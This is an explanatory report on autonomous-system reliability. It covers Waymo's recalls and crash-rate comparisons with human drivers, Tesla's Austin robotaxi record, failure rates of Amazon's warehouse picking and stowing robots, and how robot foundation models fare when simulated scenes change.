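A later release can also bring back a failure or cause a new one. The school-bus defect arose when a new prediction method made a previously harmless rule harmful. Nothing published so far shows that a later release weakened the June freeway repair, but Waymo could check by running the spring and autumn closures through both versions of the software.

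Some repairs seem to have lasted. Between December 2022 and 2024, NHTSA collected 16 reports of Waymo cars hitting gates, chains and similar objects. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* reports that the company finished installing new software in December 2024 and filed a recall the following May. Waymo claimed in the filing only that the software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. None of the later recalls described above concerns gates or chains, though minor collisions could have continued without leading to another recall. Software may be easier to fix for a chain across a driveway than for a school bus or a road crew, because the chain doesn't move and the right response is nearly always to stop, but this is also an inference.

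Restricting where the cars drive can be more dependable than changing how they drive, if the software can reliably identify where the restriction applies. Freeways are marked on the map, so a ban on them works for as long as it is in place. School-bus hours are also known in advance, and pausing the cars during those hours in Austin would have prevented the January violation. The time and place of a flash flood are not known in advance, so the car itself has to detect the danger and respond correctly. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but did not stop.

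Before California lifts its freeway order, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, a wider range than the incidents that led to the order. A convincing demonstration would use closures that Waymo's engineers had not seen while preparing the fix.

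## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers despite these failures?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in five US metropolitan areas. Researchers outside the company have also found a large difference. The evidence does not yet cover freeways or establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile, and no other company has published enough data to show whether its cars do as well.

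### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Phoenix accounted for 92 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for 9 million. On its public data page, Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

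| Type of crash | Waymo | Human estimate | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% (84 to 97) |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | 86% (74 to 94) |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% (36 to 58) |

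The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The ranges account for random variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human estimate.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious once a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, so some recent crashes may be missing from the count. Five more would still leave a reduction of 86%.

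The figures have changed little as the fleet has grown. In March 2026, after 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes. Its June update, *From the road* (2026), put the reduction at 94% after 220 million miles. The reduction for all injury crashes was 82% both times. Each update includes the earlier miles, so the percentages would change slowly in any case. Similar results in different cities are better evidence, as Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, points out in the June update.

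The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. The main one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the current data, this is still the type with the most injury crashes avoided, with 15 for Waymo against an estimated 404 for human drivers. The percentage reduction is slightly larger for single-vehicle crashes, with 2 against 72. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

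### How Waymo estimates the human rate

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic mileage for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's mileage includes only its own car in a collision, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the fair comparison. Nationally, counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

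The next step adjusts for place, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city. In essence,

human benchmark = Σ wᵢ · (crashed vehicles in area i / vehicle miles in area i)

where wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in area i. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice elsewhere. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 80% of its driving there, the benchmark becomes 5.2, nearly twice as high.

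Waymo corrects its human benchmark for crashes that people don't report to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the benchmark for these by about 47%. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

The mileage data does not record the time of day, so the benchmark cannot adjust for higher crash rates late at night. This may make Waymo look less safe by comparison if its cars do more of their driving after dark than other cars do. Waymo also supplies both the crash reports and the mileage used to calculate its crash rate. It publishes the mileage voluntarily. Federal rules require it to report crashes, but Cruise's omissions in 2023 showed that such reports can be incomplete.

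### Checks by outsiders

The most thorough independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation. It used a different method to make driverless cars and human drivers comparable. Driverless-car companies had to report even slight scrapes, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

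Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same regions, also excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The obvious weak point is the judgement about what people would report, but that judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. Across all companies, 16% of the incidents the researchers set aside showed some sign of police involvement. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless cars, adding those incidents would raise their total to about 113, still 44% below the human figure.

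Waymo told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study confirms its own analyses. The study did find that Waymo had a lower crash rate, but the results varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on only two crashes.

Part of the gap in San Francisco comes from which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Teoh and colleagues used drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo then drove mainly in the city itself. Their human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's current benchmark is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Most of the difference probably comes from where Waymo drives, and Waymo's benchmark seems fairer for dense streets. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be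 47% below the human rate of 1.27.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures. About half of Waymo's cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk. If those cars had carried people and injuries had been as common as in the occupied cars, the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, covered all driverless-car companies and found that 28% of the automated cars' crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside its cars or not, and that airbags deploy in empty cars too. The airbag point is a good one, because the similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that the cars do avoid harder impacts.

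Insurance claims are another way to compare the two, and they don't depend on police reports. In a study that the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. A later study of about 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the cars were compared only with people driving newer vehicles, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. Waymo was involved in these studies, so they are not fully independent.

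Several critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, a group that includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Streetsblog USA (2026) called that average far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers without knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody does. As a rough lower limit, even if bad drivers caused half of all human injury crashes while driving hardly any miles, the remaining drivers would have nearly three times Waymo's injury crash rate.

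David Zipper of MIT's Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Professional ride-hail drivers might be the better comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted that comparison in San Francisco, but had data from only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says no public data supports such a comparison across a range of crash types. Zipper is right that this question remains open, but ride-hail drivers would have to be several times safer than other motorists to match Waymo's injury record.

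### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a federal investigation, describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles on the street. The collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

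Waymo said its car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. School Transportation News reports that Waymo also claimed a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the claim is right, the car's quick reaction greatly reduced the harm.

Waymo attributed the figure to a "peer-reviewed model" in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026). Peer review of a model does not show that its assumptions fit a particular street. The comparison also starts only when the child appears, and puts a human driver in "this same situation". NHTSA is asking whether the car was appropriately cautious before then, near a school at drop-off time.

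A slightly lower approach speed could have prevented the collision. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow from speed v₀ to speed v is proportional to v₀² − v². For the Waymo car, which slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, this is 17² − 6² = 253. If it had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child from any speed below √253, or about 16 mph. Human drivers react more slowly and would have needed a lower speed, but a careful one might already have been driving at 10 mph. Even if Waymo's claim is true of the last second, a careful person might not have hit the child at all.

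This crash is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's statistics. That total is far below the estimate of 93 for human drivers, but neither number measures how Waymo's cars or human drivers perform near schools.

### What the crash rates leave out

Crash rates leave out traffic violations that don't cause a crash. The NTSB recorded no collision when a Waymo car passed a loading school bus in Austin in January 2026, so the event doesn't count toward Waymo's rate. Neither do the cases where cars drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. Waymo has also excluded freeways from the comparison until it has driven enough miles on them. The crash comparison remains fair because police records also leave out human drivers' harmless violations.

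Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't include untouched vehicles. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two drivers behind it collide with each other, the crash doesn't appear in Waymo's crash rate.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm answer. Waymo does not report them separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would amount to about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so even a count of two would fall just short of the usual 95% standard for showing that Waymo is safer. RAND's target of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths, and Waymo has changed its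 software many times while accumulating its miles.

### Tesla's much smaller record

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of about one crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers.

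That comparison makes Tesla look worse than the evidence supports. The human figure covers only crashes reported to the police, and it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles lowers it to about 300,000 miles. A fairer comparison is with Waymo's driverless cars, which had about 7 reported incidents per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' sample. Tesla's rate was about 17, more than double that, even though it had people in the cars to prevent crashes. This is only a weak reason for concern, because Tesla's mileage is an estimate, Teoh and colleagues excluded incidents in places such as car parks, and the reporting rules changed just before Tesla's service began.

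Tesla also withheld the descriptions that outsiders would need to judge its crashes. EVXL reported in February 2026 that the company had redacted every description as confidential business information and had taken five months to add an injury and a hospitalisation to one report. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, on the blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories, says that Tesla later released the descriptions of all 17 incidents until then.

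More recent reports look better. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two incidents between mid-June and mid-July, both in which a human driver hit a stationary, empty Tesla. But Electrek counted only 14 Tesla robotaxis running without a safety monitor in June. If each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover about 63,000 miles in a month. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin implies about an 80% chance of driving that distance without an injury crash. A month without causing a crash is therefore almost no evidence that so small a fleet is safer than human drivers. Tesla would need to publish its driverless mileage by city to allow a proper comparison.

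### How a low average and repeated failures fit together

An average crash rate weights each situation by how often it occurs, like the average error in a test. Suppose that a driverless car has 0.15 crashes for every human crash in 99.9% of its driving, but ten for every human crash in the remaining 0.1%. Assuming that human risk is the same in both, its overall figure is

0.999 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.16

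The car is ten times as dangerous as a human driver in the rare situations, but they lower its overall reduction in crashes only from 85% to 84%. Fixing the fault would therefore barely change the overall crash rate, so a stable rate cannot show whether a recall worked.

The average crash rate is the better guide for someone choosing how to cross Phoenix on an ordinary evening, and it strongly favours Waymo. It should also weigh heavily in a city's decision on whether to allow the service, because a ban would send many passengers back to human drivers. But a school district needs to know how the cars behave around its buses and children, which a citywide crash rate doesn't measure.

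Emergency planners need evidence about events such as earthquakes, which may not occur in years of ordinary driving. Cities new to the service also have to judge how well its safety record elsewhere applies to them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo now operates in more than ten major cities, while its published comparison covers five areas.

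California made the same distinction in its November 2026 order. The state barred Waymo from freeways, where its cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes and the crash comparison does not apply, but let the cars keep running on surface streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

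## Why has picking objects in warehouses been so hard to automate?

Even in a building arranged around it, a warehouse robot has to handle a great variety of goods, whether it is picking (taking items out of storage) or stowing (putting them in). A single Amazon warehouse holds more than a million different products, according to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025). New products keep arriving, so a robot often has to handle items that were not in its training data.

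Amazon's engineers have published results for several of their robots. The figures are the company's own, but they include thousands of failures sorted by type.

### Why some objects are hard to pick up

Many warehouse robots lift goods by suction. A suction cup holds an item only while its rim seals against the surface, and air leaks in if the surface is crumpled or curved. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Amazon's warehouses. Plush toys and plastic bags change shape under the cups. Bottles, spatulas and rolls of tape offer few good places to attach, and transparent packaging is also hard to handle. A bottle of protein powder is round and heavy, and a camera can't measure its weight. A bad grasp can also open a box or damage a book.

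Nearby items make picking harder. The item a robot needs may be under or behind something else, or the robot may pick up two at once, which engineers call a multi-pick. Park, Kulick and colleagues explain in *Vulcan Pick* that when a robot lifts an item straight up out of a container, gravity helps by holding the other items down. A robot pulling an item sideways off a shelf doesn't get this help. Friction can drag the neighbouring items along, and they fall once they pass the edge.

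Amazon's shelves make this harder. Mobile robots carry tall fabric shelving units, called pods, to the stations where people or robots fill and empty them. Each pod contains dozens of bins, with elastic bands and a raised lip at the front of each bin to keep the goods in during the trip. The bands partly hide the contents from cameras and catch on items being put in. A person typically uses one hand to move the bands and the items already in the bin, and the other to put the new item in.

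### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon ran a yearly contest on a simplified version of these tasks from 2015 to 2017. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (Kumar, Majumder and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 rules. Teams knew the roughly 40 household objects in advance. In the picking task, a robot had 15 minutes to take 12 listed items from a shelf, one from each bin. In the stowing task, it had to move 12 items from a box to the shelf. Teams lost points for taking the wrong item, dropping one or damaging anything.

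A Dutch team won both the stowing and picking tasks. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the team's robot stowed 11 of 12 items in just over seven minutes and dropped the twelfth while handling another item. In the picking task, it succeeded with 9 of 12. Twelve items are too few to estimate reliability precisely, since a robot with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to almost 100% could plausibly stow 11 of 12.

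The contest exposed several separate weaknesses. In a questionnaire printed in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016), the organisers asked the 2015 teams for separate counts of items delivered, items lost on the way and wrong items picked. Kumar's team, which came fifth in stowing in 2016, reported that its object recognition was about 90% accurate. At that rate, a robot has only a 28% chance of recognising all 12 items on a list. Several teams also found that neither suction nor fingers could handle every item, so they built grippers that combined the two.

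The 2017 picking task used 32 items, and teams saw half of them only 45 minutes before their run. Park and colleagues report that the winning method succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt. That is about 86 successful grasps an hour.

Even this contest was far easier than warehouse work. Hudson and colleagues point out that it used tens of items, while a warehouse has millions. A working robot must also stow each item where someone can see and reach it later, without knocking other goods to the floor.

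### Robin: sorting packages

Amazon's largest published volumes come from an easier task. Its Robin arms lift packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and place them one at a time on small mobile robots. Boxes, bags and envelopes vary less than the products inside them. The arm can also take packages in any order, starting with whichever looks easiest, and removing one often makes the next easier to reach.

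*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software chooses which package to pick and how to grasp it. A neural network outlines each package in the camera image and labels its material. The software then proposes several grasps per package, each with a contact point, an angle and a choice of which of the arm's eight suction cups to switch on. A second model estimates each grasp's chance of success from measurements such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface, the number of active cups and how well they line up with the surface. A package's score is the score of its best grasp. The software goes down the ranked list and carries out the first movement the arm can make without a collision.

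The second model learned from about 394,000 picks in Amazon's warehouses. Failures were rare in the original records, so the team included extra ones to bring failures to 15% of the training data.

In a trial with more than a million picks per method, the best hand-written ranking rule succeeded 92.3% of the time and the learned ranking 93.7%. Robin handled up to five million packages a day during the study, and at that volume the improvement prevents about 72,000 failures a day. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, a later paper by the same team (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023), gives a peak of six million packages a day and a total of more than two billion.

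The model predicts failures only moderately well. For picks near the centre of a package, its AUC was 0.76, about halfway between guessing and a perfect ranking. The team found that many failures came from causes the model had no information about, such as worn suction cups. Training on more recent picks improved the predictions, which suggests that conditions had changed, although the recent dataset was also larger.

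Adding picks from random positions on the packages to the training data also helped, especially with grasps far from the centre. But collecting this data causes some extra failures in a company's own warehouses. Under the hand-written rule, letting the robots pick from random positions lowered their success rate from 92.3% to 90.6%.

### Stowing: finding and making space

Amazon's employees stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand. The company designed its stowing robot to handle 80% of the items in a warehouse at 300 an hour.

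A person first takes items out of a plastic box, sets aside damaged goods and anything unsuitable for the robot, such as liquids, and lays the rest on a conveyor. One person can supply three robots, each with a rack that holds up to 32 items. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and models trained to see through the elastic bands map the contents of each bin. The software estimates how much room each bin has, including room the robot could make by pushing items together. It then chooses an item, a bin and a movement.

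One machine turns the item to fit, and another hooks the bands aside. The stowing arm holds the item between two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts. If the item needs more room, the arm slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin and sweeps the contents to one side, while force sensors measure the space this creates. If there is enough room, the belts feed the item in. If there isn't, or if the robot detects a jam, it pulls the item back and returns it to the rack.

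The robots have made more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. Human observers checked and labelled the latest 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Harmless failure (the robot keeps the item) | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Most defects were items that fell to the floor, which happened in 3.8% of all attempts. Another 0.24% of attempts damaged something, and 0.8% caused other problems, such as an item sticking out of its bin.

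Sweeps fail more often partly because the robot has to predict how a crowded bin will respond to a push. Using images alone, the software underestimated the available space by 36 mm on average. Force readings from an earlier sweep of the same bin removed this bias, but individual estimates still varied with a standard deviation of 34 mm. Soft items are a particular problem because they bend instead of pushing back. In one case, a bagged soft toy caught on the edge of the bin, folded downwards and fell out, and the force sensors gave little sign that anything was wrong.

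The bands failed to open fully in 4.8% of stows, and these cases caused 19% of the drops. The robot still attempted these stows because 60% of them succeeded and trying took only one to four more seconds. That rule would be sensible if failures only wasted time, but some of them leave items on the floor. Hudson and colleagues say this behaviour has to change as Amazon adds more robots.

Speed is less of a problem. In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. In a separate trial on one robot, the same matching method reached 308 an hour, and a learned method reached 326. The monthly average, which a customer would need to plan staff levels, was 27% below the trial result for the same method. Stoppages and fuller pods could explain the difference.

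### Vulcan Pick: finding one particular item

Picking items for a customer's order is harder than sorting packages because the robot can't substitute an easier item. Amazon's Vulcan Pick system photographs an opened bin, identifies the ordered product, attaches a suction tool and pulls the product onto a conveyor just below.

Before sending a request to the robot, Amazon's software checks earlier images of the bin. It looks for an item that it can identify, with nothing in the way, enough room to clear the bin's lip and a surface suitable for suction. Requests that fail any of these tests go to people. The check reduced the share of requests for which the robot failed to find a workable plan from more than 60% to below 20%.

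The system ran in a working warehouse for about six months from October 2024 and processed more than 12,000 requests for items from customers' orders. Park and colleagues give a breakdown for January to March 2025.

| Stage | Requests | Share of those assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Elastic bands opened | 6,403 | 97.6% |
| Extraction attempted | 5,157 | 78.6% |
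| Extraction successful | 4,690 | 71.5% |

The published success rate of 91% is the share of attempted extractions that succeeded. In 1,246 cases, the robot opened the bands but found no safe way to take the item, usually because every possible grasp risked a collision or another item was in the way. People completed the requests that the robot did not.

In about two-thirds of the failed extractions, the item stayed in the bin, often because the suction was too weak. In another quarter, the robot picked more than one item. It took the wrong item 16 times, sometimes because two products differed only in a detail such as the colour of the earbuds, and it damaged items seven times. Tracking the item by camera during the pull raised the success rate from 86% to 91%, because the robot could correct its grasp or push back a neighbouring item that had started to move.

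The station ran for about six hours on weekdays, so 12,000 requests in six months is only about 15 an hour. Early faults and a shortage of suitable requests may have lowered the rate, but the trial does not show that the system can match a person's output.

### What a failed pick costs

Wang and colleagues explain why a single success rate is a poor measure of the cost of failed picks. If the robot fails to pick up an item but leaves it in place and undamaged, it can try again. If the item falls to the floor, a person may have to fetch it, and it may obstruct other robots. Picking two items at once causes errors later in the process, and someone has to remove and replace a damaged item.

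Defects can use up most of the labour that a stowing robot saves. Suppose a person needs two minutes to deal with each defect. Defects occur in 4.8% of attempts, so they would take up nearly seven seconds of human work per stored item. Supplying the robots, with one person for every three, adds a little over five seconds. The total is about 12 seconds, compared with 15 for stowing the item by hand, so the robot saves less than three seconds of labour. Lowering the defect rate to 1% would raise the saving to about eight seconds. The two-minute figure is only an assumption, and people drop things too, but the calculation explains why Hudson and colleagues want to concentrate on defects rather than harmless failures.

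Damage has to be rarer still. If robots took over 80% of Amazon's manual stowing and damaged items at the rate in the labelled sample, they would damage about 32 million items a year. Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage in the sample. Some books were also damaged when their pages folded back on the way in, and the gripper crushed some light boxes because it squeezed everything with the same force. Adjusting the grip to the item's weight should prevent most of the crushing, but protecting books may require special movements.

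Better prediction can reduce expensive failures. Wang and colleagues trained a model on colour images, depth images and maps of item types from Amazon's picking stations. On recorded picks, it had an AUC of about 0.91, four or five points higher than an earlier model that used measurements chosen by experts. They used it for about 17,000 real attempts over one week. They estimate it could reduce drops by 41% and mispicks by 38% compared with the existing method, but multi-picks by only 2%.

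They give these reductions without the underlying counts, which makes them hard to judge. If 1% of attempts had previously ended in a drop, a 41% cut would mean about 100 drops instead of 170, which is unlikely to be chance. If the rate had been 0.1%, the same cut would mean about 10 instead of 17, which could easily be chance. The small effect on multi-picks suggests that the robots need a separate solution for those.

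### Can these rates fit an estimate of over 99%?

After interviewing roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse deployments, including Amazon's Vulcan, are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's own figures are much lower, but measured reliability depends heavily on what counts as a success.

| Way of counting | Stowing robot | Vulcan Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 85.9% | 90.9% |
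| Success per item, if the robot retries every harmless failure | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Attempts that damage nothing | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The middle row is calculated on the assumption that each retry has the same chances as the first attempt and that the robot keeps trying until it succeeds or causes a defect. In practice, an item the robot has failed to pick once is probably harder than average, so the true figures would be lower.

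Retries alone could raise Robin's success rate above 99%. Li and colleagues report a rate of 98% over more than 200 million production picks, although smaller tests gave 96.2% and 93.7%. If a second attempt on a package were independent of the first, a robot with a 98% success rate would fail twice on only 0.04% of packages, and one with a 93.7% rate would do so on 0.4%.

Refusing hard items raises the rate further, and the whole operation can come close to 100% if people pick the items the robot can't. A warehouse manager who counts correct deliveries may therefore accurately report 99.9% for a station whose robot completes 71.5% of its requests alone.

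The interviewees may also have had simpler work in mind, since Rivière and Denain's other example is Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads cardboard boxes from containers. Their report appeared almost a year after Amazon's trials ended, and the robots may have improved in that time. But they say Vulcan rarely needs human help, which was not true in early 2025, when people had to finish more than a quarter of the requests. Their estimate is believable for sorting packages with retries, or for avoiding damage, but Amazon's published results don't support it as a rate of unaided success with varied goods on crowded shelves.

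### Changing the task to suit the robot

Amazon put these robots to work before they could do everything a person does. Its engineers narrowed the range of items, redesigned the workplace and made many failures easy to undo.

Narrowing the range of requests has drawbacks. The hardest items stay with people, and when Vulcan Pick abandons a request, a mobile robot may have to carry the whole pod to another station, which can cause congestion. Narrowing the range also makes progress harder to measure. Park and colleagues plan to relax the eligibility check as the system improves, so a better robot could have a lower success rate than before because it receives harder requests. A fair comparison would give both versions the same mix of requests.

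The redesign replaces human dexterity with several simple machines. A person stowing a book uses the same two hands for the bands, the neighbouring items and the book, while Amazon's robot uses a hook, a plank and a pair of conveyor belts. Because one machine can fetch the item while another opens the bands, the robot nearly matches human speed, even though people are still faster at rearranging a bin. The drawback is that much of this equipment suits only Amazon's pods.

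Limiting the harm from a failure can be easier than preventing it. In early versions of Vulcan Pick, items left the bin too fast and fell to the floor. The engineers considered adding fingers to the gripper, but instead built a conveyor that rises to just below the bin and catches the items. This reduced damage and saved time, because the arm no longer had to carry each item away. Similarly, a stowing robot loses only about 20 seconds when an attempt fails but it keeps hold of the item, whereas a car cannot undo hitting someone.

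Other companies surround their models with safeguards too. Fortune (2026) reports that Nomagic, which makes warehouse picking robots, has built what it calls a harness around its AI so that customers can rely on the system from the first day while the model improves. The company expects better models to make parts of the harness unnecessary. Nomagic also makes a machine for one kind of box, the Shoebox Picker, which won an industry award in 2026 for handling two-piece shoeboxes without the lids falling off. This suggests that the remaining problems are very specific.

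Park and colleagues fix the most common failure, then the next, but they expect this to become less efficient as the causes grow more specialised. They have begun testing movements that a model learns from simulated examples. In early tests on real robots, these succeeded about as often as the hand-written ones and sometimes recovered from near-failures, such as when taking an item from the bottom of a stack. But learned movements are harder to fix when they fail. An engineer can often find and correct a fault in a hand-written rule, while a learned movement needs retraining, and the team then has to check that the robot can still do everything it did before.

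## How well do general-purpose robots work outside the laboratory?

Amazon's warehouse arms rely on equipment designed for one kind of shelf, and most of it would be useless in a kitchen. Other companies hope to avoid designing a new robot for every job by using robot foundation models, which are pretrained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on particular tasks. Controlled trials show that broad pretraining helps robots cope with change, but their success rates still fall, often steeply, when the camera, the objects or the starting position differ from those in training. The best-documented paid work these robots have done so far is folding towels and napkins.

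### From camera images to movements

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's next movement. Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action policies, which map camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions, according to the AI company Anthropic. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) explains in detail how one model of this general kind works. The Toyota Research Institute built the model for a pair of robot arms at a table.

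The model receives images from up to six cameras, the position of each robot hand, how far each gripper is open, and a written instruction. It returns 20 numbers for each of the next 16 time steps. Each arm has ten of these numbers, with three for the hand's position, six for its orientation and one for how far the gripper opens. The robot carries out the first eight steps, which take just under a second, and then the model generates another 16 steps from new images.

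The model produces these numbers by diffusion. It starts with random numbers and repeatedly removes some of the noise:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α · (Aᵏ − γ · ε(O, Aᵏ, k))

Here Aᵏ is the set of planned movements with k rounds of cleaning left, O is what the robot observes, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and a fixed schedule sets α and γ. In training, the engineers add known noise to a movement that a person demonstrated, and the network learns to predict that noise. This is imitation learning, so the robot can drift into situations that no demonstration covers. Frequent replanning helps only if the new images resemble images in the training data.

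Toyota's team pretrained the model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, a third of them its own and the rest from public collections. People recorded most of the demonstrations by steering robots remotely. The team then finetuned copies of the model, training each further on demonstrations of a single task. Other makers start from a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web. According to Rivière and Denain, all these makers are betting that broad pretraining produces better robots than training from scratch on each task. A robot that has handled many cups in many rooms should have a better chance of handling a new cup in a new room.

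### What happens when a simulated scene changes

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket. Many models now succeed on these tasks more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. A model can therefore score well by repeating movements it has memorised.

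The researchers checked this by changing the scene. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, a robot told to pick up the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on empty air. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". Across the benchmark, success rates fell to nearly zero when the researchers moved the objects or altered the task. The exception was π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, which succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects.

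If the scene alone reveals the task, a model can ignore the instruction during training without performing any worse. Toyota's team avoided this in part of its simulation by giving different tasks the same starting scene, so that the model needed the instruction to tell them apart.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, covering seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for two models from that study, for one of them after extra training, and for MCF-Proto, a newer method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026). On the unchanged tasks, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored 94% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 98%.

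| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 14% | 56% | 93% | 70% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6% | 22% | 30% | 66% |
| Wording of the instruction | 59% | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| Lighting | 85% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| Background | 81% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Image noise | 79% | 79% | 89% | 84% |
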